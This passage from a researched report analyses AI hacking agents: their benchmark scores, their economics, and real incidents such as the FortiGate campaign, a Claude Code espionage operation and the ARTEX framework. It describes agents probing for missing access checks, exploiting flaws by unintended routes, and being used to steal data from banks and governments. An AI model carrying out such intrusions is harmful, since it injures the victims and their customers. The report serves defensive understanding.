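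A missing limit on retries then slowed the recovery. When some of GitHub's Copilot services returned errors, the programs that use them retried their requests, and engineers had to control the extra traffic before they could restore service. If programs retry each failed request three times, a service that fails every request receives four times its usual load. GitHub is now limiting retries between its own services and varying their timeouts, but it says the outage was fundamentally a failure to add capacity in time.

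## How AI agents find ordinary weaknesses, and how they score in tests

The agents in the Wikimedia case mostly sent huge numbers of ordinary queries. An agent that searches for flaws also sends many requests, but it bases each one on the response to the previous one.

For example, an agent using the treasurer's account on the coaches' site sees that the web address of an invoice contains the number 1041. It guesses that the server might not check who owns an invoice, and tests this by requesting number 1040. If the server refuses with a 403 code, the check probably exists and the agent tries another idea. If the server sends an invoice addressed to a rival club, the guess was right.

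Human testers work this way too. Scanners cover only part of the loop because they work from fixed lists of tests and symptoms. A language model can devise a test for a particular page and interpret a response that no tool developer anticipated.

### Why familiar weaknesses suit agents

An agent's guesses come largely from what people have already written. Programmers have been describing SQL injection since 1998, and the models learned from their textbooks, bug reports and patches. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five open-source hacking agents 50 known web flaws to identify. The agents named the right flaw in 48% to 58% of cases without help, and in 84% to 90% with a library of verified examples. The library seems to have covered the same flaws, so the agents may have been able to look up the answers, but real attackers can also look up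 published flaws.

Agents also get quick feedback when they test for familiar weaknesses. A wrong guess usually takes one request and a second or two, and an injection flaw often produces an error message or exposes data that should be hidden. For a new kind of flaw, there is no existing description of what a successful attack looks like.

The same patterns also recur on many sites, so a guess that worked on one is worth trying on others. Thousands of organisations run the same products, and even software written for a single company has common features such as login forms, search boxes and upload pages.

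Agents only need to be familiar with a type of flaw to find instances of it, so they should also be good at finding unpublished ones.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money gains on average when

chance of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt

Suppose a break-in at a small club's website is worth $500 to a criminal and 2% of attempts succeed. The expected return is 0.02 × $500 = $10 per attempt. The table uses invented numbers to show how the expected profit depends on the cost of an attempt and the success rate.

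| Who attacks | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected return | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $400 | 2% | $10 | −$390 |
| An agent | $5 | 2% | $10 | +$5 |
| An agent | $5 | 1% | $5 | $0 |
| An agent | $5 | 0.5% | $2.50 | −$2.50 |
| A cheaper agent | $1 | 0.5% | $2.50 | +$1.50 |

Software quality matters more when attacks are cheap. At $400 an attempt, the attack is profitable only if more than 80% of attempts succeed ($400 ÷ $500), so the club is safe from this attacker whether its software lets in 2% of attempts or 20%. At $5 an attempt, the break-even rate is 1%, so cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.5% turns the attacker's gain into a loss.

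Falling costs also weaken the protection that software quality gives. If the cost of an attempt falls to $1, the break-even success rate drops to 0.2%, and the improved site is worth attacking again. Only a success rate of zero protects the site however low the cost falls. This favours remedies that remove a type of flaw altogether, such as parameterised queries, over those that make it harder to exploit.

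Long before AI, attackers could cut their costs by reusing their work. If a person spends $400 finding a flaw in a booking program that 1,000 gyms use, the cost is 40 cents per gym. This helps explain why criminals have for years scanned the internet for systems with published flaws. AI probably affects attackers' costs most for software that only one organisation runs, because they can't spread the cost of studying it over other victims.

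Attackers leave many opportunities unused when each one takes a person's time, as the 2016 break-in at the ride-hailing company Uber shows. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that checked which leaked passwords gave access to private code on GitHub. More than 100,000 worked. The pair ranked the organisations they could now reach by the popularity of their websites, and Uber was at the top. They had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, so over 99.99% went unused.

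Sanabria, who writes about security, concludes that there were too many easy targets and not enough attackers. The pair took the most promising targets in the ranking first, though, so many of the others may have been worth little. Still, low-value targets are the ones that become profitable when attempts get cheaper. The invented $5 is realistic, since Sanabria reports that one group of criminals using AI agents in 2026 spent $4.17 per target. Criminals still have to sell what they steal or extort the victim, and they risk arrest. Cheaper attempts do little to reduce that effort or risk.

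### Knowing the flaw and having to find it

Scores in controlled tests of hacking agents range from almost zero to 100%, partly because researchers tell the agents different amounts. An agent that gets a description of the flaw only has to reproduce it, as a criminal might in the weeks after the flaw is announced. An agent that gets only the software has to find the flaw first. Researchers often call the second setting "zero-day" even when all the flaws in the test have already been published, so a good score there doesn't mean that the agent attacked a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

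Four studies tested both settings. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on 15 flaws, mostly in web software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, for which finders had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 flaws, but they are memory errors, such as buffer overflows, in C and C++ programs rather than flaws in websites. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes 110 flaws in 15 web applications such as WordPress.

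| Study | Success when the agent knew about the flaw | Success when it had to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 87% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best agent in each setting | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | about 9% | 3.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 33.0% | 16.1% |

The studies can't be ranked against each other, because they tested different flaws under different rules. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as solved if any of five attempts worked, and Zhang and colleagues allowed three. But in every study the agents did at least twice as well when they were told what to look for. This means they were better at exploiting published flaws than at finding unpublished flaws of familiar kinds.

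The GPT-4 study is now mostly of historical interest. Given the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, while nine other models and two standard scanners exploited none. One of the 13 was a race condition similar to the double withdrawal from a bank account, and attackers had used a form of it in a $50 million hack of a cryptocurrency exchange. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so finding them wasn't the only obstacle.

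In 2024, the agent was cheap to use on published flaws and expensive to use on others. When it had the flaws' descriptions, an average attempt cost $3.52 and 40% of attempts succeeded, so each success cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $25. Without the descriptions, the agent made five attempts at each of 15 flaws and exploited only one. If those 75 attempts cost about the same each, that one success cost roughly $260.

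*BountyBench* includes software flaws much like those in earlier examples. In Lunary, an AI developer platform with paying customers, a missing check like the one in the gym's software let one user delete another's project.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an intermediate setting, in which the agents knew only which familiar kind of mistake to look for (the flaw's CWE type). Without any hint, eight agents found flaws that had earned a total of $9,700 in rewards, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. With the hint, the total nearly doubled, to $18,705.

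These targets were real software, but the agents had the source code, which a stranger attacking a company's website usually lacks. The agents were also better at patching flaws than at exploiting them, with the best agents patching 90% and the best attacker exploiting 67.5%.

### From 10% to 90% in a year

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 critical flaws in free web applications, all published within about six weeks in 2024. An agent could succeed in any of eight ways, such as logging in as the administrator, reading a secret table in the database or making the site unreachable. The targets were working copies of real applications, and no defenders were watching them.

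The paper reports conflicting results for its agents, which ran on GPT-4o. In its results section, the best score is 13% without a description and 25% with one, but in its introduction, the score with a description is 13%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists scores on the test over time, reports 10% without a description and 12.5% with one.

Some agents succeeded by a route the researchers hadn't intended. In one task, the description pointed to an injection flaw on a payroll page, but the agent found and used an easier one in the login form. Such successes make the score a poor measure of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but they are fairly realistic, because an attacker would use any flaw that works.

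In February 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, according to *CyberEvolver*. The comparison with 2025 is rough because OpenAI used the first version of the test, which auditors later found had scoring problems, and because some published runs covered only 34 of the 40 tasks. These problems are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

CyberGym scores rose almost as fast. The agent is given a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. In 2025 the best result was 22%, from GPT-5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June 2026, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The best models now routinely reproduce known memory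 errors from a description. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes human experts about five hours.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were improving faster than researchers could build tests for them. One response is to test agents on more steps of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find, reproduce and patch 920 real flaws.

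Access to the highest-scoring models is often restricted. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for instance, is available only to verified defenders. But restrictions may not delay wider access to similar capabilities for long. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that two Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

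### Remembered answers

A model can also score well by remembering, because most of these flaws are public and its training data may include an account of how to exploit them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that compared the same agent's performance on an old set of hacking puzzles and in live competitions. Researchers found 71 cases in which an agent had recalled the answer from its training data, and removing them lowered the average success rate by 29%.

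Wang and colleagues found no such effect in CyberGym. The four models they checked did about as well on flaws disclosed after their training data ended as on older ones, although the newer groups were small. The results may differ because a puzzle's answer is a short piece of text that a model can memorise, while reproducing a memory error requires an input tailored to a large program.

Newer figures suggest that tests using old flaws can still overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, relays OpenAI's results for the model without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting flaws, but 39% on an edition of the test labelled June to August 2026. The model may have remembered the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder.

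An attacker can use a model that remembers how to exploit a published flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Such memory makes test scores misleading mainly when people use the scores to predict how a model will do on unpublished flaws.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professional testers and several AI agents searched for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and which people depended on every day. Nobody told them which flaws to look for, so the study measured their ability to find flaws.

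The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had a strict patching policy, but each of the ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. The network had plenty of familiar weaknesses, and they got in through SQL injection, outdated server-management software, and default or weak passwords, among other routes.

The best agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It submitted 11 reports, nine of them valid. The study compares a cost of $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as a professional.

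Many of the false alarms came from misreading results. One agent reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned status code 200, which means success. But the login had failed and the server had sent back the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

Four out of five professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control product with a graphical interface, but the agents missed it because they handled such interfaces badly. The agents did exploit an old server whose page modern browsers refused to open, while every professional who tried it gave up. When Lin and colleagues gave an agent hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them but hadn't recognised the signs.

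The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran in the researchers' own agent, but only two in OpenAI's Codex. A model's low score may therefore partly reflect the agent the testers chose.

The study's targets were realistic, but its defences were less so, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals actively worked for up to ten hours, while a typical engagement lasts one or two weeks. Ten people are also too few for firm statistical conclusions, and the models date from 2025.

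### What agents find without hints

*AgentCyberRange* more closely resembles a stranger's attack on a website, because in its hardest setting the agent gets only the site's address and no source code. Of the 110 flaws in the test, 56 had been published, 36 were planted by the researchers, and 18 had never been disclosed.

In an average run, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws in the 15 test applications. An attacker needs only one flaw per site, and over three runs the model found 31 flaws across 12 of the applications. Finding at least one flaw would often be harder in practice, because the test applications averaged about seven flaws each, including planted flaws and published ones that an up-to-date site would have patched.

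Fourteen of the 31 flaws turned up in only one of the three runs. A single AI test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a site is safe, and an attacker who can pay for several runs will do better than the average score.

Most failures happened because the agent never reached the page with the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. Older scanners have the same difficulty. A long series of forms makes the flaw behind it harder to find but doesn't fix it.

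Agents also have trouble connecting the stages of a longer attack. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of credentials, login sessions and routes as they moved from one stage to the next. TechInformed quotes a similar judgement from the International AI Safety Report 2026, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". That describes AI systems at the start of the year, and the AI Security Institute has since tested newer models on long attacks through simulated networks. An attacker may not need a long attack if a site's login form has an injection flaw.

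AI agents often score much higher in narrower tests. In August 2025, AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, TechInformed reports. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) covers a study of 19 models on 300 controlled servers, in which the best model succeeded 69.3% of the time without advance knowledge of the targets. According to the article, this is not a real-world breach rate. Researchers usually make sure that a target they build has a way in, while a real site may not have one that an agent can find.

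In a comparison on challenges from the training company Hack The Box, teams using AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Speed may matter more than solving the most challenges to a criminal who can choose from thousands of easy targets.

Exploiting well-defended software is harder, even when the agent knows the flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, including attacks on a browser engine and Linux, some of the most carefully examined software in use. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 120. They reached the goal by a route the researchers hadn't intended in another 69 and 90 tasks, respectively. By June, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 39.5%, according to Neowin.

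The latest of these evaluations, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved every isolated task in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, considers the model a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is the best evidence from these tests that strong defences can still stop a strong agent. It doesn't show how much well-written code contributed, because hardening also includes measures such as monitoring the system and limiting what each part can reach.

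## What AI-assisted attackers have exploited

Controlled tests use targets chosen by researchers, but criminals choose their own and can stop looking as soon as something works. They may therefore use a model that could find unpublished flaws just to try default passwords. Incident records can show which weaknesses attackers used, although most large collections don't record whether AI was involved.

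### How breaches begin

The American telecoms company Verizon compiles one such collection every year from the files of police forces, insurers, firms that investigate break-ins and others. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. An incident counts as a breach only if somebody obtained data without permission, which excludes most denial-of-service attacks. The percentages below also exclude breaches caused by staff making mistakes or misusing their access.

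| First step in the breach | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Credential abuse (logging in with someone else's password or key) | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting (talking a victim into helping, often by phone) | not tracked | 6% |

This is the first of 19 editions in which exploited vulnerabilities came top. The figure for credential abuse fell partly because Verizon counted pretexting cases, which often involve stolen passwords too, separately for the first time. Under the old method, it would have been 16%. Attackers also use passwords after they get in, and credential abuse appears in 39% of breaches when every stage of the attack is counted.

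Verizon's categories don't match the four kinds of weakness. "Credential abuse" includes default passwords, which are a setup mistake, and strong passwords stolen from an employee's infected laptop. "Exploiting a vulnerability" includes both published and unpublished flaws.

According to jcmunera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a security blogger's summary, attackers used 29% of the 2025 flaws in CISA's catalogue before anyone had publicly disclosed them. This is a rough guide to how often the flaws were unpublished. It doesn't measure the share of victims, since criminals might use one published flaw against thousands of organisations while a spy uses an undisclosed one against only a few.

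Exploited vulnerabilities account for an even larger share in IBM's 2026 threat index, 40% of the incidents the company observed in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever*. The index also reports 44% more attacks on public-facing applications, such as websites and APIs. IBM and Verizon draw on different cases, so the gap between IBM's 40% and Verizon's 31% means little, but exploited vulnerabilities make up a large share of both.

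Neither percentage measures the use of AI, although TechRadar's headline attributes the change to it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predates the boom in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The 31% is therefore more useful as a baseline for what attackers did when most of them still worked largely by hand, using methods that were already mostly familiar.

### Slower patching

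Help Net Security blames slow patching for the rise. Verizon measured how long organisations took to fix the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue.

| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Share that they did not patch at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full patch | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
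| Share of instances still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

The last row comes from a separate set of more than a billion scan records, in which a flaw on 50 servers counts as 50 instances. In the other rows, a flaw counts as fully patched only when the organisation has fixed it everywhere. More than half of the flaws in 2025 were patched on some machines but not on others, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

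Organisations did more early patching, but the number of flaws to patch grew faster. The scan records for 2025 contain 527 million instances of flaws, almost eight times as many as those for 2022, although the number of organisations hardly changed. Organisations patched 63.7 million of these instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but the share patched this early fell from 17% to 12%.

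Some of the delay in patching looks hard to remove. In each of the four years, between 60% and 70% of instances of a flaw were still unpatched a week after a scanner detected them, despite new tools and government pressure. Verizon suggests, half seriously, that this may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast it can happen. Working exploit code for React2Shell was circulating after about 30 hours, and an attacker who moves that fast will find most systems still unpatched.

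Many attackers don't need to exploit flaws soon after they are disclosed. Verizon looked at 991 catalogued flaws that showed some attack activity over a year, and attackers tried nearly half of them almost every day (96% of days on average). About 80% of that half had received their CVE numbers before 2024, so owners had roughly two years' warning.

Other old flaws fall out of use. Once attackers have left a flaw alone for about a year, they are no more likely to exploit it in the next month than one they have never used. Verizon attributes this to a limit on how many exploits attackers can maintain at once, and adds that AI could upset the pattern by automating the work. If so, thousands of published flaws that have been safe to neglect would become worth attacking, and organisations that first patch the flaws most popular with attackers would be more exposed.

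Setup mistakes can take even longer to fix. In suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still unfixed after almost eight months. That figure is based on only 354 cases, but it is plausible because a scan can identify a missing patch by its CVE number, whereas a person has to decide whether a permission is excessive.

### What banned users asked Claude to do

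Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study people who had used Claude for malicious hacking. The study covered 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic sorted their activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as hiding a malicious file from antivirus software or sending deceptive emails.

The median account sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. (TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* gives 15 as the total number of techniques, but it is the median per account.)

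To find out whether AI was leading attackers to use unusual techniques, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that use each technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. One of these rare techniques was tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

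The 2.5% is a share of 9,897 observations, so at most about 247 were rare. If each of those came from a different account, 31% of the 793 accounts would have sought help with something rare at least once. If a few users were responsible for most of them, the share would be tiny. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which case is closer to the truth, so it doesn't measure the share of attackers who tried something unusual.

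The bigger difficulty in judging whether AI-assisted attackers use familiar weaknesses is that the same technique can exploit an old flaw or a new one. ATT&CK has an entry for exploiting remote services, meaning programs that accept connections from other machines. That entry applies whether the attacker uses a flaw published ten years ago or one that nobody has ever seen, and the technique is common in both cases. Verizon warns that "rare" in its analysis means uncommon or difficult within MITRE's existing list, not new. The 2.5% is therefore good evidence that these users mostly did familiar things, but weak evidence about how many of the flaws were published.

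Verizon also looked at which techniques for getting into a system people asked a chatbot or coding agent to help with. Phishing made up 44% of these and exploiting vulnerabilities 32%. The second figure is very close to the 31% of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, but that 31% counts successful break-ins rather than requests for help. The phishing figures are more informative, because attackers evidently like to use AI for deceptive messages, yet phishing's share of breaches did not change. Verizon guesses that better English helps weaker groups reach the usual standard without fooling more organisations.

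*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's longer version of the study, with 832 accounts, a further month of data and 13,873 observations. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malware. Only 54 used it after entering a victim's network, to move from one machine to another.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Requests to identify the user accounts on a system became more common while requests to develop attack tools became less common, which suggests that more users were already inside somebody's network.

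The rise is hard to interpret, though. The score adds up the threat that the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. It measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would have worked. A better model might contribute more and so raise the score even if the attackers stayed the same. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic may have become better at detecting serious cases. And "medium or higher" nearly always means medium. In the analysis for Verizon, fewer than 1% of accounts were high or critical.

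The accounts also belong only to people who used Claude, whom Anthropic caught, and who left enough detail for Anthropic to classify what they did, so they are not a random sample of AI-assisted attackers. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no trace with any provider. A careful attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, so that each looks harmless, may also be missing.

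### The firewall campaign of early 2026

Unlike the aggregate figures, individual cases can show which weakness let the attacker in. Amazon's security team could study one campaign in unusual detail because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and program code on a publicly readable server. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes what the team found.

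Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. A FortiGate is a Fortinet firewall, which controls what traffic can enter a company's network. The owners of these devices had left their administration pages open to the internet. The attacker searched for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough to get in because the owners had not required a second proof of identity.

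AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, also reports that the attacker exploited no technical vulnerability. In every case AWS describes, the attacker got in through what the four-way scheme classifies as a setup mistake.

A firewall's stored settings can include passwords that an attacker can recover. The group extracted these passwords with scripts AI had helped to write, then connected to the internal networks as an employee would. In the break-ins AWS confirmed, the group obtained the organisations' complete databases of login credentials. At least one organisation had a weak or reused password on its most powerful administrator account.

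The attacker used AI models from at least two companies. They used one for most of the programming and planning, and another when they got stuck inside a network. In one case, the attacker gave a model a full map of a victim's internal systems and asked for a plan to reach the ones they hadn't yet accessed. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium, and thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

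The files also recorded failures, which incident data rarely include. Once inside, the attacker tried to exploit several published flaws, one from 2019. Many attempts failed because the owner had installed the patch, had closed the relevant connection, or was running a version without the flaw. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". AWS reports that the attacker usually gave up in such cases and moved on to easier targets.

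AWS's finding is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary maintenance stops AI-assisted attackers, since the same person with the same models succeeded against neglected systems and failed against patched ones. But this attacker couldn't debug a failed exploit or adapt when a plan went wrong, and a more skilled one could have done both. Newer agents can do some of this unaided, so the finding may not hold for attackers who started a few months later.

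### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an operation in which an attacker that Verizon describes as state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave the operation the maximum risk score of 100.

The attacker connected the agent to existing open-source security testing tools and let it run them. The agent chose its next steps from what it found, and it took part in everything from studying the targets to copying out data. Guru and colleagues considered this the new part. The campaign used 30 techniques, more than the median account, but several users they rated as low risk used at least as many. In their view, a list of techniques could not have singled it out.

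This case can't be placed in any one of the four groups because Guru and colleagues don't identify the flaws that were exploited. The techniques they name include the exploitation of remote services, a label that fits old and unknown flaws equally well. The tools were standard and open-source, which makes setup mistakes and published flaws the most likely explanation, but an agent can also use such tools to find a missing check that nobody has reported.

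The case would matter even if every weakness turned out to have been published already, because a known flaw becomes more dangerous when far fewer people are needed to exploit it. The victims included governments, which skilled spies would have targeted anyway, and the agent took over work that previously needed a team of them.

### ARTEX

By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system. ARTEX is a free program that takes a goal in plain language and has AI agents carry out the steps. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub that summer, saying it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, reports that attackers had been using it since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours.

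ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. On the copies that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, especially the cheap Flash models from DeepSeek. The ARTEX data is a useful check on the Anthropic studies because the two sources mostly describe different people. Many ARTEX users would never have appeared in a list of banned Claude accounts. Both sources still show attackers automating methods that already existed.

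The best-known victims were South Korean lenders. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports break-ins at at least seven financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. The attackers took the names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories of at least 68,000 people, though the FBI counted about 67,000. President Lee Jae Myung said only that signs of AI agents had emerged in at least some of the attacks.

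Smalley's account covers what the attackers took but not how they got in, so the four-way scheme can't be applied here either. A bank's loan application page might have lacked an ownership check, as the gym's booking software did, or an employee might have left a test system open. Those would be different kinds of failure, and a patch would not have prevented either one. The attackers could just as possibly have used a published flaw in an outdated component.

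Another ARTEX campaign began with a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data. According to the FBI's alert, this gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further organisations. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted text in which the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" at those organisations. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so with this wording the number of organisations the attackers entered could be much smaller.

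Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes these attacks as logging in rather than breaking in, often by using trust that the victim had already granted to someone else. The four-way scheme does not classify such attacks well. If an attacker steals a supplier's valid key to a customer's system, the customer's software may contain no flaw. The weakness is then at the supplier, or in the decision to give the supplier so much access.

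The spread of ARTEX also shows that a takedown achieves little once software is public. The developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes another FBI notice and reporting by The Hacker News, cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

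According to the same summary, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the program.

### "New or novel"

The most direct official statement about which weaknesses these attackers use is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November 24 blog post by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, such as ARTEX.

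The NCSC added that the tools the agents run don't give attackers any ability they lacked before. But the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later work by agents or people.

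The findings of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) strongly support the more limited claim that most AI-assisted attacks so far have used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC investigates serious incidents across the British economy and has no product to sell. It also had reason to report any new kind of flaw, because it would have needed to issue new advice.

But "new or novel" could refer to the individual flaws or to their types. If it refers to types, the weaknesses may include unpublished flaws of familiar types.

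The NCSC's examples suggest the broader reading, under which even the unpublished injection flaw in McKinsey's chatbot would not count as new or novel. One example is a forgotten key, which is a setup mistake. Another is an unprotected API, which could result from a setup mistake or from a programmer never writing a login check. *AI attack tools are finding forgotten systems in minutes*, a page from fromIT, which sells security services, lists simpler examples from the NCSC's findings: old websites, default passwords and open logins.

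In the cases where the entry point is known, the criminals who attacked the firewalls and Darktrace's decoy got in through setup mistakes, and the decoy's attacker then used a published flaw. A security start-up and a customer's booking agent found the clearest unpublished flaws, at McKinsey and the gym respectively. Criminals may not have needed to look for unpublished flaws while so many easier openings existed. A handful of cases can't establish this, but it fits with attempts taking little money or effort. If it is true, closing the easy openings will push some attackers towards the harder ones.

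The NCSC's finding covers what the agency had seen by late November, mostly over about twelve weeks, so it doesn't rule out attacks elsewhere with zero-days built by AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on its casework and on data from more than 625,000 customers, is slightly less categorical. It describes the evidence of entirely novel types of attack as "limited rather than absent" and says this evidence may grow.

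### Attacks that nobody notices

The NCSC also found that the new frameworks send so many requests that defenders can easily spot them. This skews the statistics, because an agent that tries thousands of familiar weaknesses in quick succession will set off alarms, while one that exploits a single unknown flaw may send only a few requests, none of which matches a known attack.

If attacks through unknown flaws are harder to notice than attacks through familiar weaknesses, records of AI-assisted break-ins will understate the share that use unknown flaws. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 90 of 100 break-ins are noisy and use familiar weaknesses, and the other ten are quiet and use unknown flaws. If victims notice 80% of the noisy break-ins and 10% of the quiet ones, the records will contain 72 noisy cases and one quiet one. Unknown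 flaws will then appear in 1.4% of recorded break-ins, when the true share is 10%.

Even in this example, familiar weaknesses account for nine in ten break-ins. For unknown flaws to be the more common route, victims would have to miss a very large number of quiet attacks. If half of all break-ins were quiet and detection rates stayed the same, unknown flaws would make up 11% of the records. Statements like the NCSC's would then be hard to explain. The bias therefore casts much more doubt on the strong claim, which allows no exceptions, than on the weak one.

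Investigators know much more about the methods of attackers who leave their own systems exposed, which also biases the evidence. AWS learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker stored everything unencrypted on a public server. Researchers studying ARTEX found over 1,600 of its control pages open to the internet in early November. Such attackers are probably not the most skilled, and they may also choose the easiest targets.

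Finally, incident data lag behind the technology. Verizon's breach data ended in October 2025, and both Anthropic studies ended by March 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Verizon's team warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by publication. The ARTEX cases are recent, but most of those attackers used cheap models rather than the strongest ones.

The NCSC's two latest statements show how wide this gap has become. The November statement, which called the weaknesses familiar, was about what attackers were doing with the models they had. A week later, on December 1, the agency announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. This announcement was about what the best models can do. Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaws.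 If Chinese models stay four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks, attackers could have similar abilities by the middle of 2027, and the incident reports covering that period will come out even later.

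## Flaws nobody knew about

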